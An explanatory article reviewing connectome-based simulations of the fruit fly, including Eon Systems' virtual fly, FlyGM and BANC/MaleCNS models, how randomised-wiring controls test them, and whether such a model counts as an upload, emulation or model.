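The sphinx learned to walk, and Brunton and colleagues call its walking "highly realistic" in both joint angles and leg coordination. They plot examples of its joint movements over those of real flies but give no error score, so the sphinx is hard to compare with other virtual flies. They conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity" and that the model reveals nothing about worms or flies.

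Their explanation is that the worm's wiring only has to produce a rich enough mixture of signals. A fixed network with many loops turns its inputs into many changing patterns, and a trained decoder can learn which combination of them moves each joint correctly. Engineers call this reservoir computing, and it often works with random connections. In the sphinx, the worm neurons' activity also rose and fell in time with the steps, because the leg sensors were driving it. The decoder was therefore receiving scrambled information about where the legs were, which is useful for moving them.

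### The missing random network

Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, but they did not test this. One *eLife* reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled version of the worm's wiring, and some simpler system in place of the worm. Another pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The *eLife* version does not yet include any of these controls.

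The preprint's main claim is that a model can walk realistically with the wrong brain, and one example is enough to show that without the controls. The controls are needed for the stronger claim that the wiring made no difference. The team could not have recognized a meaningless model by looking at its walk. A third reviewer asked how they would have recognized one if they had not built it that way on purpose, for example if they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors properly.

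Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the work, said in The Transmitter that such a project needs a control, which is to build a randomly connected connectome and see whether it can produce the same behaviors. Cowley thinks even about 300 neurons provide enough variety for deep learning to find patterns that move a fly's legs reasonably well.

The simplest way to build the comparison network is to keep the number of neurons and connections the same and place the connections at random. This is a weak control because it also removes the brain's hubs, the neurons with unusually many partners. A stricter method is to pick two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swap their ends, so that A connects to D and C to B. After enough swaps, each neuron has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before but mostly different partners.

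If a simulated fly with shuffled connections does as well as the original, its behavior does not depend on exactly which neurons connect to which. If it does worse, the shuffling destroyed something useful, though not necessarily the circuit the modeler had in mind.

### How far the criticism reaches Eon's fly

Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network might generate a walking fly if someone connected it to NeuroMechFly as Eon did. If Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the brain model to the body, as the article reports, much the same objection applies to its fly as to the sphinx.

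Eon Systems says that only the controllers learned and that people chose the links between brain and body by hand. If so, nothing in the setup adapts automatically to an arbitrary network. A random network would have to activate the same few descending neurons as the real wiring, at the right time, to make the fly groom.

Most random networks would probably fail to make the virtual fly eat. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights of the brain model, sugar activated MN9, which the fly needs in order to feed, in only 1 network out of 100. But hand-tuning is also a way of fitting a model, if a slower one. Someone who spent as long adjusting each shuffled network as Eon spent on the real one might get more of them to produce feeding.

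The criticism applies more to walking than to grooming or feeding. The controllers produce the leg movements, and walking forward would hardly be evidence that the fly's own wiring is needed even if they didn't, because a constant input to oDN1 would keep the fly walking with almost any wiring. Grooming when dusty and feeding on contact with sugar could be evidence, but only if other wiring does worse after similar tuning.

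Eon could test this by keeping the body, the controllers and the arena and replacing the wiring with many rewired versions, each tuned as carefully as the original. Its technical post reports no such test, and outsiders cannot run one on Eon's system without the missing code. The method is practical, though. Minnick and colleagues used a rewired control in a different untrained model, where the real wiring brought the fly to 95% of odor sources and the rewired version to 18%. (The next section describes that work.)

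Shiu suggested calling the fly a digital twin or an embodied model in reply to this criticism. Shiu also told The Transmitter that the company had partly wanted to show that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction. Shiu conceded a point about the name, but does not say in the article whether a random network would do as well, which was Turaga's question.

### A trained controller built on the fly's wiring

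In February 2026, a few weeks before Eon's video, Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University posted *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, which did compare the fly's wiring with alternatives in a moving body. They used the FlyWire map as the layout of a trainable network called FlyGM. Unlike Eon's brain model, which leaves the legs to a controller, FlyGM is given a path to follow and controls the joints directly.

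FlyGM has one unit for each neuron. Each unit holds 32 numbers that change from step to step, and it does not fire spikes. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 readings, including leg angles, touch, vision and the target path, into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by synapse count and by whether the connection excites or inhibits. A trained rule, the same for every unit, then combines that sum with adjustable numbers specific to the unit to set its next state. A trained decoder reads the brain's output neurons and operates 59 controls in the Janelia fly's body.

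FlyGM first learned to copy an existing controller for the same body, then improved through reinforcement learning. It learned to start walking, walk straight and turn. With separate training, it also learned to fly.

Jin and colleagues compared FlyGM with a random network, a rewired network in which each neuron kept its number of connections, and a standard layered network with no wiring map. FlyGM learned to copy the existing controller faster and more accurately than all three. The researchers then measured how well the simulated flies followed a path, and the table gives the average error in the direction the fly faced, in degrees. The sharper of the two turns is faster than one full circle per second.

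| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentler turn, 3 cm/s | Sharper turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first row and the third, 8.3 degrees against 13.6 on the sharper turn. That comparison gives the real wiring an advantage, because the rewired network had no synapse counts or signs. Comparing the second row with the third is fairer, and it cuts the real wiring's lead by about half on the sharper turn but barely changes it on a straight path. The rewired fly's position error was within 6% of FlyGM's in all four conditions, and slightly smaller in two.

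These results suggest that the arrangement of connections helps this kind of network learn to keep a fly facing the right way. They are much weaker evidence about how a fly's brain controls walking. FlyWire's map doesn't include the nerve cord, so FlyGM uses brain wiring in its place, and a trained decoder links the brain's output neurons to the joints.

FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, although in the fly's central brain it mostly inhibits. In the untrained 2024 model, the same change stopped bitter taste from suppressing feeding. FlyGM still walks, even when all its connections are made equal and positive, which removes all inhibition between neurons. A living brain without inhibition would probably have a seizure. Training evidently compensates for errors that would seriously affect the animal, so walking well is not evidence that FlyGM uses the wiring as a fly does.

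Jin and colleagues also examined activity within the trained networks. Sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity with the real wiring but not with random wiring, a difference they attribute to the biological wiring. But they compared the real wiring only with the random network, which walked worst of the three, so the difference may partly reflect how well each network had learned the task. The rewired network would have been a better comparison.

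### The choice of control can decide the result

An apparent advantage for real wiring can come from how researchers set up the comparison. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of a moving edge. When the real wiring and a random network both started from settings already trained on the real wiring, the real wiring's error after five training steps was 0.514, against 0.698 for the random network. When both started from the same random settings, the difference nearly disappeared.

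The real wiring had also seemed to need less neural activity, but this advantage disappeared when Dhiman used a control that preserved each neuron's number of connections. That part of the study is less convincing because Dhiman made only about one swap for every six connections, which left at least two-thirds of the wiring unchanged, and compared the networks after only five or ten training steps. A difference might have appeared with more training.

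Shuffling the wiring can also give the control an advantage. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) let simulated flies evolve for 600 generations in a world where they had to find food by smell. Their brains used a compressed version of the FlyWire map. By the end, flies with rewired brains did better than flies with the real wiring.

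Park traced this to shortcuts from smell to movement. In the compressed map, only 0.012% of the output from smell neurons goes directly to descending neurons. Standard shuffles raise that share to more than 10%. When Park kept the connections at both ends in place and rewired only those in between, the average difference nearly vanished. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring improved its results in all ten repetitions. A living fly might have little use for such shortcuts because, unlike the fly in Park's simple world, it has to do much more than follow smells.

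Training can make up for shuffled wiring even in a circuit whose layout seems to suit its job, such as the fly's internal compass. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes a pilot in which networks were trained to keep track of a heading. Over 40 time steps, networks with 70% of their connections moved did as well as networks with the real wiring. The pilot was small, and the network with the real wiring failed from one of the three random starting points, so the results don't establish how much the layout matters over longer periods.

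Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, argue that a test of specific wiring should have inputs and outputs that follow the anatomy, with no learned parts. The choice of measurement also matters, because in their untrained models of the nerve cord, many rewired networks produced a rhythm as readily as the real one, but none coordinated opposing muscles as strongly.

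In general, the more flexible a model's trained parts are, the less its behavior reveals about the wiring. Shiu and colleagues could adjust only one value in the 2024 brain model, so they could do little to compensate for wrong connections. FlyGM has more than four million adjustable numbers in its units alone, besides those in its encoder, shared rule and decoder. Training can therefore make many different networks walk, and a successful walk rules out very few of them.

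## Simulations since then that include the nerve cord

Eon's fly needs a ready-made walking program because its wiring map stops at the neck. The BANC and MaleCNS wiring maps include the nerve cord, so a modeler can follow a signal from the senses to the legs. When Minnick and colleagues simulated BANC, the signal from a pulse of odor reached the descending neurons within 12 milliseconds and the leg motor neurons within 24.

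A model built on one of these maps has its own leg motor neurons, so it can move a body without a trained decoder. This avoids the main objection to FlyGM and the digital sphinx. The model also includes circuits that a brain-only model lacks. Bates and colleagues, who published BANC, describe the fly's nervous system as a set of local loops from sensory neurons to output neurons, supervised by the brain regions for learning and navigation. If they are right, Eon's map leaves out much of the circuitry that controls the fly from moment to moment.

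### A walking rhythm from three neurons

Many animals can walk without input from the brain. Biologists attribute this to central pattern generators, circuits that turn a steady input into a rhythmic output, but nobody had identified the neurons of such a circuit for walking in any animal. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues looked for one in the wiring of the fly's nerve cord in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025). Their preprint came out before Eon's video, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

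The team simulated the part of the nerve cord that controls the front legs, using 4,604 neurons from a map of a male fly's cord. The model neurons have smoothly varying firing rates instead of spikes, partly because some neurons in an insect's nerve cord never spike. Nobody has measured each neuron's threshold or response time, so the researchers drew these values at random from plausible ranges and ran each test many times. They gave a constant input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn, and only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One of these was DNg100, which biologists already knew could make a fly walk, even without its head.

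To find the source of the rhythm, the team removed neurons from the model one at a time, putting a neuron back if the rhythm stopped without it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, they ended up with the same three neurons, which they call E1, E2 and I1. DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1, which inhibits E1 and E2. When E1 and E2 fall silent, I1 loses its input and stops firing, so E1 can respond to DNg100 again. The same circuit occurs six times in the nerve cord, once for each leg.

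Two of the model's predictions held up in living flies. Driving DNg100 harder made the model's rhythm faster, and stronger light on DNg100 made headless flies walk faster. The model also predicted a rhythm from DNb08, a type of neuron whose function nobody had studied. When the researchers activated it in headless flies, the legs moved rhythmically, as if searching for the ground. Pugliese and colleagues did not test E1, E2 and I1 in flies, because that would require new genetic lines. The model's rhythm also roughly matches the stepping rate of real flies, but this is weaker evidence because the rhythm's speed depends on response times the researchers chose.

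The timing between the simulated fly's left and right legs was inconsistent, and some muscles that flies probably use for walking stayed inactive. A second team, led by Salil Bidaye at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience, traced connections from walking commands and found a five-neuron circuit, which shares one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), this circuit also excites neurons that inhibit the matching circuit on the other side, which may be how left and right legs alternate. Bidaye's team also tested oDN1, the neuron that sets the walking speed of Eon's fly. Switching it on made headless flies walk, but they seemed to need feedback from their legs to coordinate all six.

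### Which parts of the rhythm need the real wiring

Many kinds of wiring can produce a rhythm. Guan and colleagues drove DNg100 in models of all six legs, built from two maps of male flies. They found that some rewired versions of MaleCNS were nearly three times as rhythmic as the original.

The team scored how well the real wiring and rewired versions coordinated opposing muscles. The score is positive when the muscles alternate and negative when they pull together. The real MaleCNS wiring scored 0.31, while the best of 40 rewired versions scored about 0.15. In the other map, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the best rewired version scored 0.08.

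The researchers traced this advantage to an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which pathways that excite one muscle inhibit the opposing muscle. To test this, they swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons while keeping the strength of each neuron's input nearly the same. The rhythm continued, but the muscles no longer alternated.

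Muñoz Arias reached a seemingly different result in *The cyborg fly*, where shuffling the synapse counts was enough to stop nearly all of the leg rhythm. But Guan and colleagues searched 132 settings for each network, whereas Muñoz Arias used one level of input per map, at which the real wiring already oscillated well. Some of his shuffled networks might have oscillated at a different level.

### Fifteen known pathways

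Minnick and colleagues simulated the whole BANC map as 172,433 neurons, keeping every setting of the 2024 brain model. The map labels 6,404 of these cells as something other than neurons, but they produce almost none of the activity. Before adding a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly was already known from experiments. They wrote down the criteria in advance, and to pass, a pathway also had to lose most of its effect when they rewired the network.

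Seven pathways passed and four failed. The remaining four produced only part of the expected result, or produced it only after the researchers added something missing from the map. The table shows some of the tests whose target was a single identified type of neuron. The giant fiber is the descending neuron that triggers escape, and LC4 and LPLC2 are visual neurons that respond to approaching objects.

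| Pathway | Share of the target's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on the proboscis to MN9 | 7.6%, through relay neurons | Passed |
| LPLC2 to the giant fiber | 6.5% | Passed |
| LC4 and LPLC2 to the giant fiber | 8.7% | Passed |
| LC4 alone to the giant fiber | 2.2% | Failed at the test's firing rate of 40 hertz, but worked from 80 hertz |
| Giant fiber to the jump motor neuron | 0.5% | Worked only with an added connection |
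| Sugar on the legs to MN9 | 0.02% | Failed |

Missing electrical synapses can affect a simulation's results, as with the giant fiber. In a living fly, this neuron excites the jump motor neuron through both electrical and chemical synapses, but the map lacks the electrical ones and records only 13 chemical ones across both sides. When the researchers manually added a connection to represent the electrical synapses, the motor neuron responded.

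The other passes were the suppression of feeding by bitter taste, a grooming command called DNg12, and two types of steering neuron, DNa02 and PFL3. DNg12 activated the front-leg motor neurons and hardly affected the other legs, as a grooming command should.

The two steering results are less convincing, so seven out of 15 is a slightly generous score. They passed because stimulating a neuron on one side increased activity in the legs on that side, as the criterion required. But in this simulated body, more activity in the legs on one side lengthens their steps, which turns the fly toward the other side. In a living fly, DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, so the fly turns toward that side. The model's DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side only when the team added random background activity, and even then the result narrowly missed the threshold for a pass.

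Minnick and colleagues concluded from these tests that a pathway conducts when it supplies about 2% or more of its target's input. They propose this as a prediction to test in living flies, and it could help biologists decide which routes on a wiring map to investigate first. The tests don't locate the threshold precisely, because the giant fiber's chemical synapses supplied 0.5% and failed, while LC4 supplied 2.2% and worked only when it fired quickly.

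The rule also can't hold for every neuron in the model, because a model neuron fires when its total input is large enough, whatever percentage comes from one pathway. The two MN9 neurons together have 4,608 input synapses, so 2% is 92 synapses. For a neuron with 500 input synapses, 2% is only 10, too few to make it fire even at 200 hertz. The rule probably worked here because the targets were large neurons with many inputs.

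### Finding food with a hand-written steering rule

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body. Every 50 milliseconds, the program set the activity of the smell and looming neurons based on the fly's surroundings, and used the activity of the leg motor neurons to set the size of each leg's steps. The body's own walking controller produced the steps themselves, as in most work with NeuroMechFly.

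Twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas containing 32 odor sources, most of them behind walls. The flies reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with rewired connections. In another test, the researchers replayed recorded leg commands to flies that started facing 30 degrees to one side, without letting the flies' senses affect their movements. These flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when their senses worked.

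These results seem to show that the fly's wiring can find food, but a hand-written rule did the steering. It took two numbers. One, *e*, ranges from −1 to 1 and compares the odor on the two sides of the head. The other, *v*, is the valence, which measures whether the fly should approach or avoid an odor. It comes from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the brain's memory center: the program subtracts the spikes of the neurons that promote avoidance from those of the neurons that promote approach, then divides by a constant. When *v* is positive, the rule shortens the steps on the side where the odor is stronger:

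step size = (1 − 0.8 × |e| × v) × normal step size

The program never reduces the steps below 30% of their normal size. With the real wiring, *v* averaged 1.41, so a clear difference in odor cut the steps to that minimum and the fly turned sharply. With rewired connections, *v* averaged 0.11, the steps on that side stayed at about 91% of normal, and the fly barely turned.

The left-right comparison uses the same gain, −500, as the formula that earlier steered NeuroMechFly to a smell without a brain model. The brain supplies only the valence. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In a separate arena, they showed that fixing *v* at 1.44 restored most of the rewired fly's ability to find food.

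Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and tested this more thoroughly. The table gives the average number of the 32 sources that the flies reached. All the flies used BANC.

| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Rewired | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, steering rule off | – | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, *v* fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
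| Rewired, *v* fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, *v* fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

The rebuild did not match the original score, perhaps because Muñoz Arias had to fill in details such as the arena layout. Even so, the last four rows clearly show that without the rule, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the rule and a fixed *v*, even a fly without a mushroom body did as well as one with the real wiring.

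The gap between 95% and 18% is still evidence that shuffling disrupts the path from the smell neurons to the mushroom body's output, but not that the wiring contains a circuit for navigating to food. The replay result is also weak evidence about the wiring, because any controller that steers by its senses is likely to get lost if it starts out facing the wrong way and cannot correct itself.

### Learning to avoid an odor

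The mushroom body has a larger role in the learning experiment. Minnick and colleagues supplied a learning rule, as Asis did. The rule could weaken 8,377 connections from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons when the simulated fly received a reinforcement signal while foraging. Training lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, and the steering rule then turned the fly away from the odor. All 20 flies reached the odor's source before training, but none did afterward.

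With BANC's wiring as published, however, the flies did not learn to link the odor with the reinforcement. They avoided the odor just as strongly when the researchers had given the reinforcement without the odor. About two-thirds of the model's Kenyon cells, far more than in a living fly, fired whether or not an odor was present, so the learning rule weakened much the same synapses with or without the odor.

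The correction described earlier, which cut the output of one class of smell neuron to 15%, also solved this problem. Flies that received the odor and the reinforcement together then avoided the source, while all 20 that received only the reinforcement still reached it. The model can therefore learn an association, but only when the researchers supply a correction to the wiring, a learning rule and a reinforcement signal.

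Other projects had the same problem with smell. In Muñoz Arias's version of BANC, an odor set off self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons until he corrected the sign of one neuron and removed a pathway. In a hobbyist project using MaleCNS, described below, about 410 cells in the smell and memory centers switched on and never switched off. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to one map or program.

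### What emerges when both maps control a body

Muñoz Arias also tested a wider range of behavior, using both BANC and MaleCNS. He used the neuron equations of the 2024 brain model, but for MaleCNS he lowered the weight per synapse from 0.275 to 0.18 millivolts because that map contains far more synapses. Where the wiring did not produce a behavior, he added a labelled substitute that could be switched off. The table shows the results and names the substitute wherever a "yes" depended on one.

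| Behavior | Female map (BANC) | Male map (MaleCNS) |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the proboscis to sugar on its tip | Yes | Yes |
| Resist a push on a leg joint | Yes, more weakly | Yes |
| Signal escape from an approaching object | No | Yes, with an added detector to read the escape neurons |
| Back away from a touch on the antenna | No | Yes, if not already walking, with NeuroMechFly's walking controller moving the legs |
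| Extend the proboscis to sugar under the feet | No | No |
| Stand up or walk on six legs without a substitute | No | No |
| Fly stably without a substitute | No | No |

Feeding seems to depend more on which types of neuron connect, and how strongly, than on each cell's exact partners. MN9 stopped firing when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections between different types of neuron, and almost stopped when he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts. Shuffling partners within a cell type made little difference.

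The leg reflex also persisted when Muñoz Arias replaced the motors in the legs with springs, simulated muscles and geared electric motors. It appeared in 39 of 40 combinations of map and motor setting. Walking speed varied much more, from about 5 to 14 millimeters per second, even though the legs followed the same walking program.

That program was NeuroMechFly's own controller, because the wiring could not make the fly walk. When the leg motor neurons controlled the joints directly, the fly could not hold itself up and tipped over. Its front legs often alternated, but all six legs never coordinated. The fly flew stably only with a trained flight controller, although descending neurons could trigger turns and climbs through that controller.

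One fly of each sex is too few to tell whether the differences between the maps reflect sex, individual variation or mapping errors. BANC's failure to signal escape, for example, may be partly due to its incomplete labels for the left eye. Muñoz Arias traced another difference to the wiring itself. The halteres, a pair of small organs that sense rotation during flight, have excitatory routes to the main flight muscles that are 4 to 20 times stronger in MaleCNS than in BANC. Nobody yet knows whether living flies use these routes.

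According to Muñoz Arias, a 2026 preprint by Aldunate Rodríguez, *Embodied whole-CNS emulation of Drosophila melanogaster*, lists behaviors that emerge from MaleCNS and others that do not.

### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

The public learned of these maps before most of this research appeared. Google announced MaleCNS on 3 September 2026, and by the following Monday software engineers were showing the fly's wiring "playing" Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported. Demonstrations with Minecraft, Beat Saber and a robot soon followed, and one person had the virtual fly trade cryptocurrency.

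Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations, but after checking those whose source he could find, he concluded that most, including the overtrained Beat Saber fly, did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, or used machine learning to adjust the network itself to suit the game. In those cases, as with FlyGM, a good performance is weak evidence about the original wiring.

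An untrained version is difficult because many cells in the early stages of a fly's visual system signal with gradual changes in voltage, whereas every neuron in these models has to fire spikes. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), the documentation for a hobbyist's simulation of MaleCNS, reports that the signal from the eye is lost at the second stage of processing. Neurons further along fired at 0.9 hertz whatever the image showed. According to the same page, a Doom project called DOOMFLY and a similar one called Fly64 added current or background noise to help the signal through, but still reported silent or weak responses. A character on the screen can keep moving under these conditions, but the image has little influence on what it does.

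The hobbyist worked around the problem by using ordinary software to detect motion in a webcam image and stimulate the fly's motion-detecting neurons directly. The signal then travels through the wiring. For example, stimulating the neurons that detect approaching objects made the giant fiber fire at 132 hertz. The simulation drives a small walking machine, though the machine's own mechanism makes the steps. The machine's motion sensors send signals back to the fly's balance neurons and leg sensors, which closes the loop.

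Muñoz Arias connected the output of the trained visual model that Eon had used to matching neurons in MaleCNS. The visual signal had a small effect on the fly's behavior, steering it by about 4 degrees per second when a striped drum turned around it. But some shuffled networks did about as well, so Muñoz Arias does not claim that the effect depends on the fly's particular wiring.

### How the results bear on Eon's fly

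Eon's premise is that a map of connections, with synapse counts and signs, contains enough information for simple model neurons to reproduce behavior. The newer studies support this for short pathways with a known input and output. Simulated sugar input activates MN9 in models built from maps of three different flies, so the 2024 model's feeding result does not depend on a peculiarity of FlyWire. Pugliese and colleagues also used the wiring to predict the effect of a neuron that nobody had studied, which is stronger evidence than reproducing a known result.

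The premise holds less well for behaviors that need coordination. In Muñoz Arias's study, the nerve cord produced a reflex and, with a different kind of model neuron, a rhythm in single legs, but it could not keep the fly standing. If Eon adds a nerve cord to its fly, as it has suggested, the fly might therefore still need its walking program.

None of these groups tested Eon's system, which uses a different map and connects the brain to the body through links the company has not released. The closest comparison is Muñoz Arias's walking fly, in which three types of descending neuron drive the same kind of controller. Rewiring the brain in such a system would test whether those few neurons fire at the right moments, but it could not show that the wiring produced the walk.

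Eon gives sugar on a leg as an example of an input to its brain model. Living flies do extend the proboscis when they taste sugar with their legs, but neither Minnick and colleagues nor Muñoz Arias could get that signal to MN9 in their simulations, because the route is too long and weak when synapse counts set the strength of connections. If Eon's program responds to sugar on a leg by stimulating the taste neurons of the proboscis, it gives the virtual fly a shortcut that living flies don't have.

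## Whether the result is an upload, an emulation or a model

Andregg called the virtual fly an upload, Wissner-Gross called it an emulation, and Shiu has suggested calling it an embodied model. "Model" is accurate. "Emulation" could arguably describe the brain model on its own, but not the whole system. "Upload" is wrong in the sense most people would have taken from Andregg's post.

### What the words claim

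Many researchers use definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a study of what it would take to run a human brain on a computer. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* uses a weather forecast as an example of a simulation. It calculates how the atmosphere will change, but its approximations are coarser than the real processes, so its predictions are good for next week and become unreliable further ahead. A laptop uses an emulator to run a game made for the Nintendo 64, a 1990s console. The emulator reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so it can run games that the emulator's programmers never tried. It doesn't reproduce the electric currents in the original chips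 because the games don't depend on them.

Calling a simulation an upload implies that it copies a particular individual. An uploaded photograph is the same photograph, and a rough sketch of it would not count as a partial upload. By this standard, an uploaded fly could do everything the original could and would react to new situations as she would have.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version of the first two definitions. Suppose that a system has an internal state *x*, that a rule *f* changes the state from moment to moment, and that a rule *g* turns the state into outputs *O*:

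x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here *I* is the input. A computer model has its own state and its own rules, *F* and *G*. It simulates the system if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the system only if *F* also matches *f*, so that the similar outputs do not come from *G* alone.

That condition is a problem for Eon's fly. If the outputs are leg movements, the motor controllers belong to *G*, and they make the walk look real, so even a perfect match with a living fly's walk would not make the system an emulation. If the outputs are instead the spikes of descending neurons, the controllers no longer matter, and the question is whether the brain model's activity changes as a fly's does.

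No brain model could meet the strict version exactly. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's random noise. An emulated fly could then take a different path to the banana from the original's, as long as the original might have taken it.

### Could the brain model be an emulation?

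Whether the result is an upload, an emulation or a model depends on how much detail a modeller can safely leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have a level below which the details stop mattering, just as the exact currents in a chip don't affect the game running on it. They call this scale separation. Simple model neurons with the right wiring and settings could emulate a brain if that level is the spiking neuron, but not if it is lower, however good the wiring map is.

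Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, from abstract modules to quantum physics. Experts at their 2007 workshop mostly expected human brain emulation to need a level between 4, which models spiking neurons, and 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. The 2024 brain model is at level 4. The experiments in living flies suggest that this is enough for some circuits and not for others. The model reproduces the response to sugar fairly well, but not the effect of Usnea or the sense of smell.

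*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of a longer report, lists five minimum requirements for calling something a brain emulation. The table applies them to the brain model without its virtual body.

| Requirement | The 2024 brain model |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the neurons | 91.5% of those in the full map |
| An accurate map of the synapses | A real map, but most detected synapses are not attached to a known neuron on both sides |
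| A diversity of cell types | Neurons are excitatory or inhibitory, and otherwise identical |
| At least point neurons | Yes |
| The timescale of spikes | Yes, although nobody has tested the timing closely |

On the first row, the model narrowly misses the web summary's threshold for a "whole brain", 95% of neurons, but narrowly passes the 90% threshold in the full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. If Eon has moved to the full map, its version passes both. The third row is the more serious problem, because two kinds of neuron capture little of the diversity of a brain with more than 8,400 cell types.

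Passing all five would not mean that the emulation was accurate. The report treats faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match the animal, as a separate measurement.

Eon had ready access to these distinctions. Shiu, who owns shares in the company, is one of the report's five authors, and Andregg is among the experts they thank. Andregg thanked Sandberg as an adviser in the thread that announced the upload.

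### How "uploaded" spread

In March 2026, an article by Robert Hart in The Verge collected endorsements from famous people. The mildest was Musk's "wow". Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to reverse his own ageing, wrote "this is amazing". Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE technology competitions, called the fly "a living being".

AI accounts on X and Reddit repeated the captions as fact, and content farms turned them into news stories and asked whether humans were next. The headline of We Got This Covered's *Scientists just uploaded a fly's brain into a computer* also called the result a "manmade horror". In Futurism, Tangermann repeated Wissner-Gross's line that the brain now had "somewhere to go". The Carboncopies Foundation singled out the Futurism report as "entirely uncritical" because it described the fly's detailed movements without explaining that they came from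 the body model. Gizmodo was a little more careful, reporting that Eon regards the fly as an early and imperfect form of uploading.

People were still applying the word "upload" to simulated flies six months later, when hobbyists began playing with the new male wiring map. In September, IFLScience ran the headline *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026). The same week, *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) described other stunts, including parallel parking and cutting doner kebab. None of this was Eon's work, and headline writers might have used the word anyway. But Mineault thought the misunderstanding common enough to say near the start of a post that "we have not uploaded flies".

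### What scientists and philosophers told The Verge

The specialists Hart interviewed objected to the claim and to how little Eon had published to support it. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a laboratory for neuroscience and AI at the University of Montreal, said that the first posts had "obscured critical" details. The technical post helped, but Bakhtiari thought it came late and was not enough to validate the claims. He had expected a report with the software and simulation environment, so that others could reproduce the work. Bates, the Harvard fly researcher who co-wrote the 2024 paper, said that the group had "under-delivered", that the fly does not fly, and that the claim of a real uploaded animal was not credible.

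Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. According to Hart's summary, Nayebi objected that Eon had the connections but not their strengths or the neurotransmitters. Taken literally, this is a bit too harsh, since the brain model includes rough estimates of both.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics said that nobody should ever use the phrase "uploaded animal", because whole-brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought that biology mattered to behavior, so Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind and thereby "some of the fly". This allows for a partial upload, which is close to the position Andregg later took.

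### The Carboncopies statement

In its statement on the fly, the Carboncopies Foundation calls the demonstration a "clever integration" of earlier work but rejects the claim that it is an upload. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it had no reason to want the project to fail. In 2025 it had held a workshop on how to validate brain models, in which Shiu and Lappalainen took part.

The foundation's main complaint is about the body. A controller that can already produce walking will turn a noisy or badly timed command into a tidy step, which hides the brain model's errors. The foundation suggests that even a random signal could produce movement that looks like fly behavior. This objection and Turaga's similar one are more convincing for walking than for feeding.

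Carboncopies therefore wants researchers to test the circuits inside the model, both when the simulated fly is performing a task and when it is not. They could check, for example, whether its internal compass works like a living fly's, and whether its response to the same input depends on its internal state, as a living fly's does when it is hungry or well fed. The foundation also asks whether the supposed upload carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual. If not, in its view, the result is "a generic model, not an upload".

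The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* supports this emphasis on internal workings with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that produced it, and a video of a fly walking to a banana contains even less.

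### The case against "upload"

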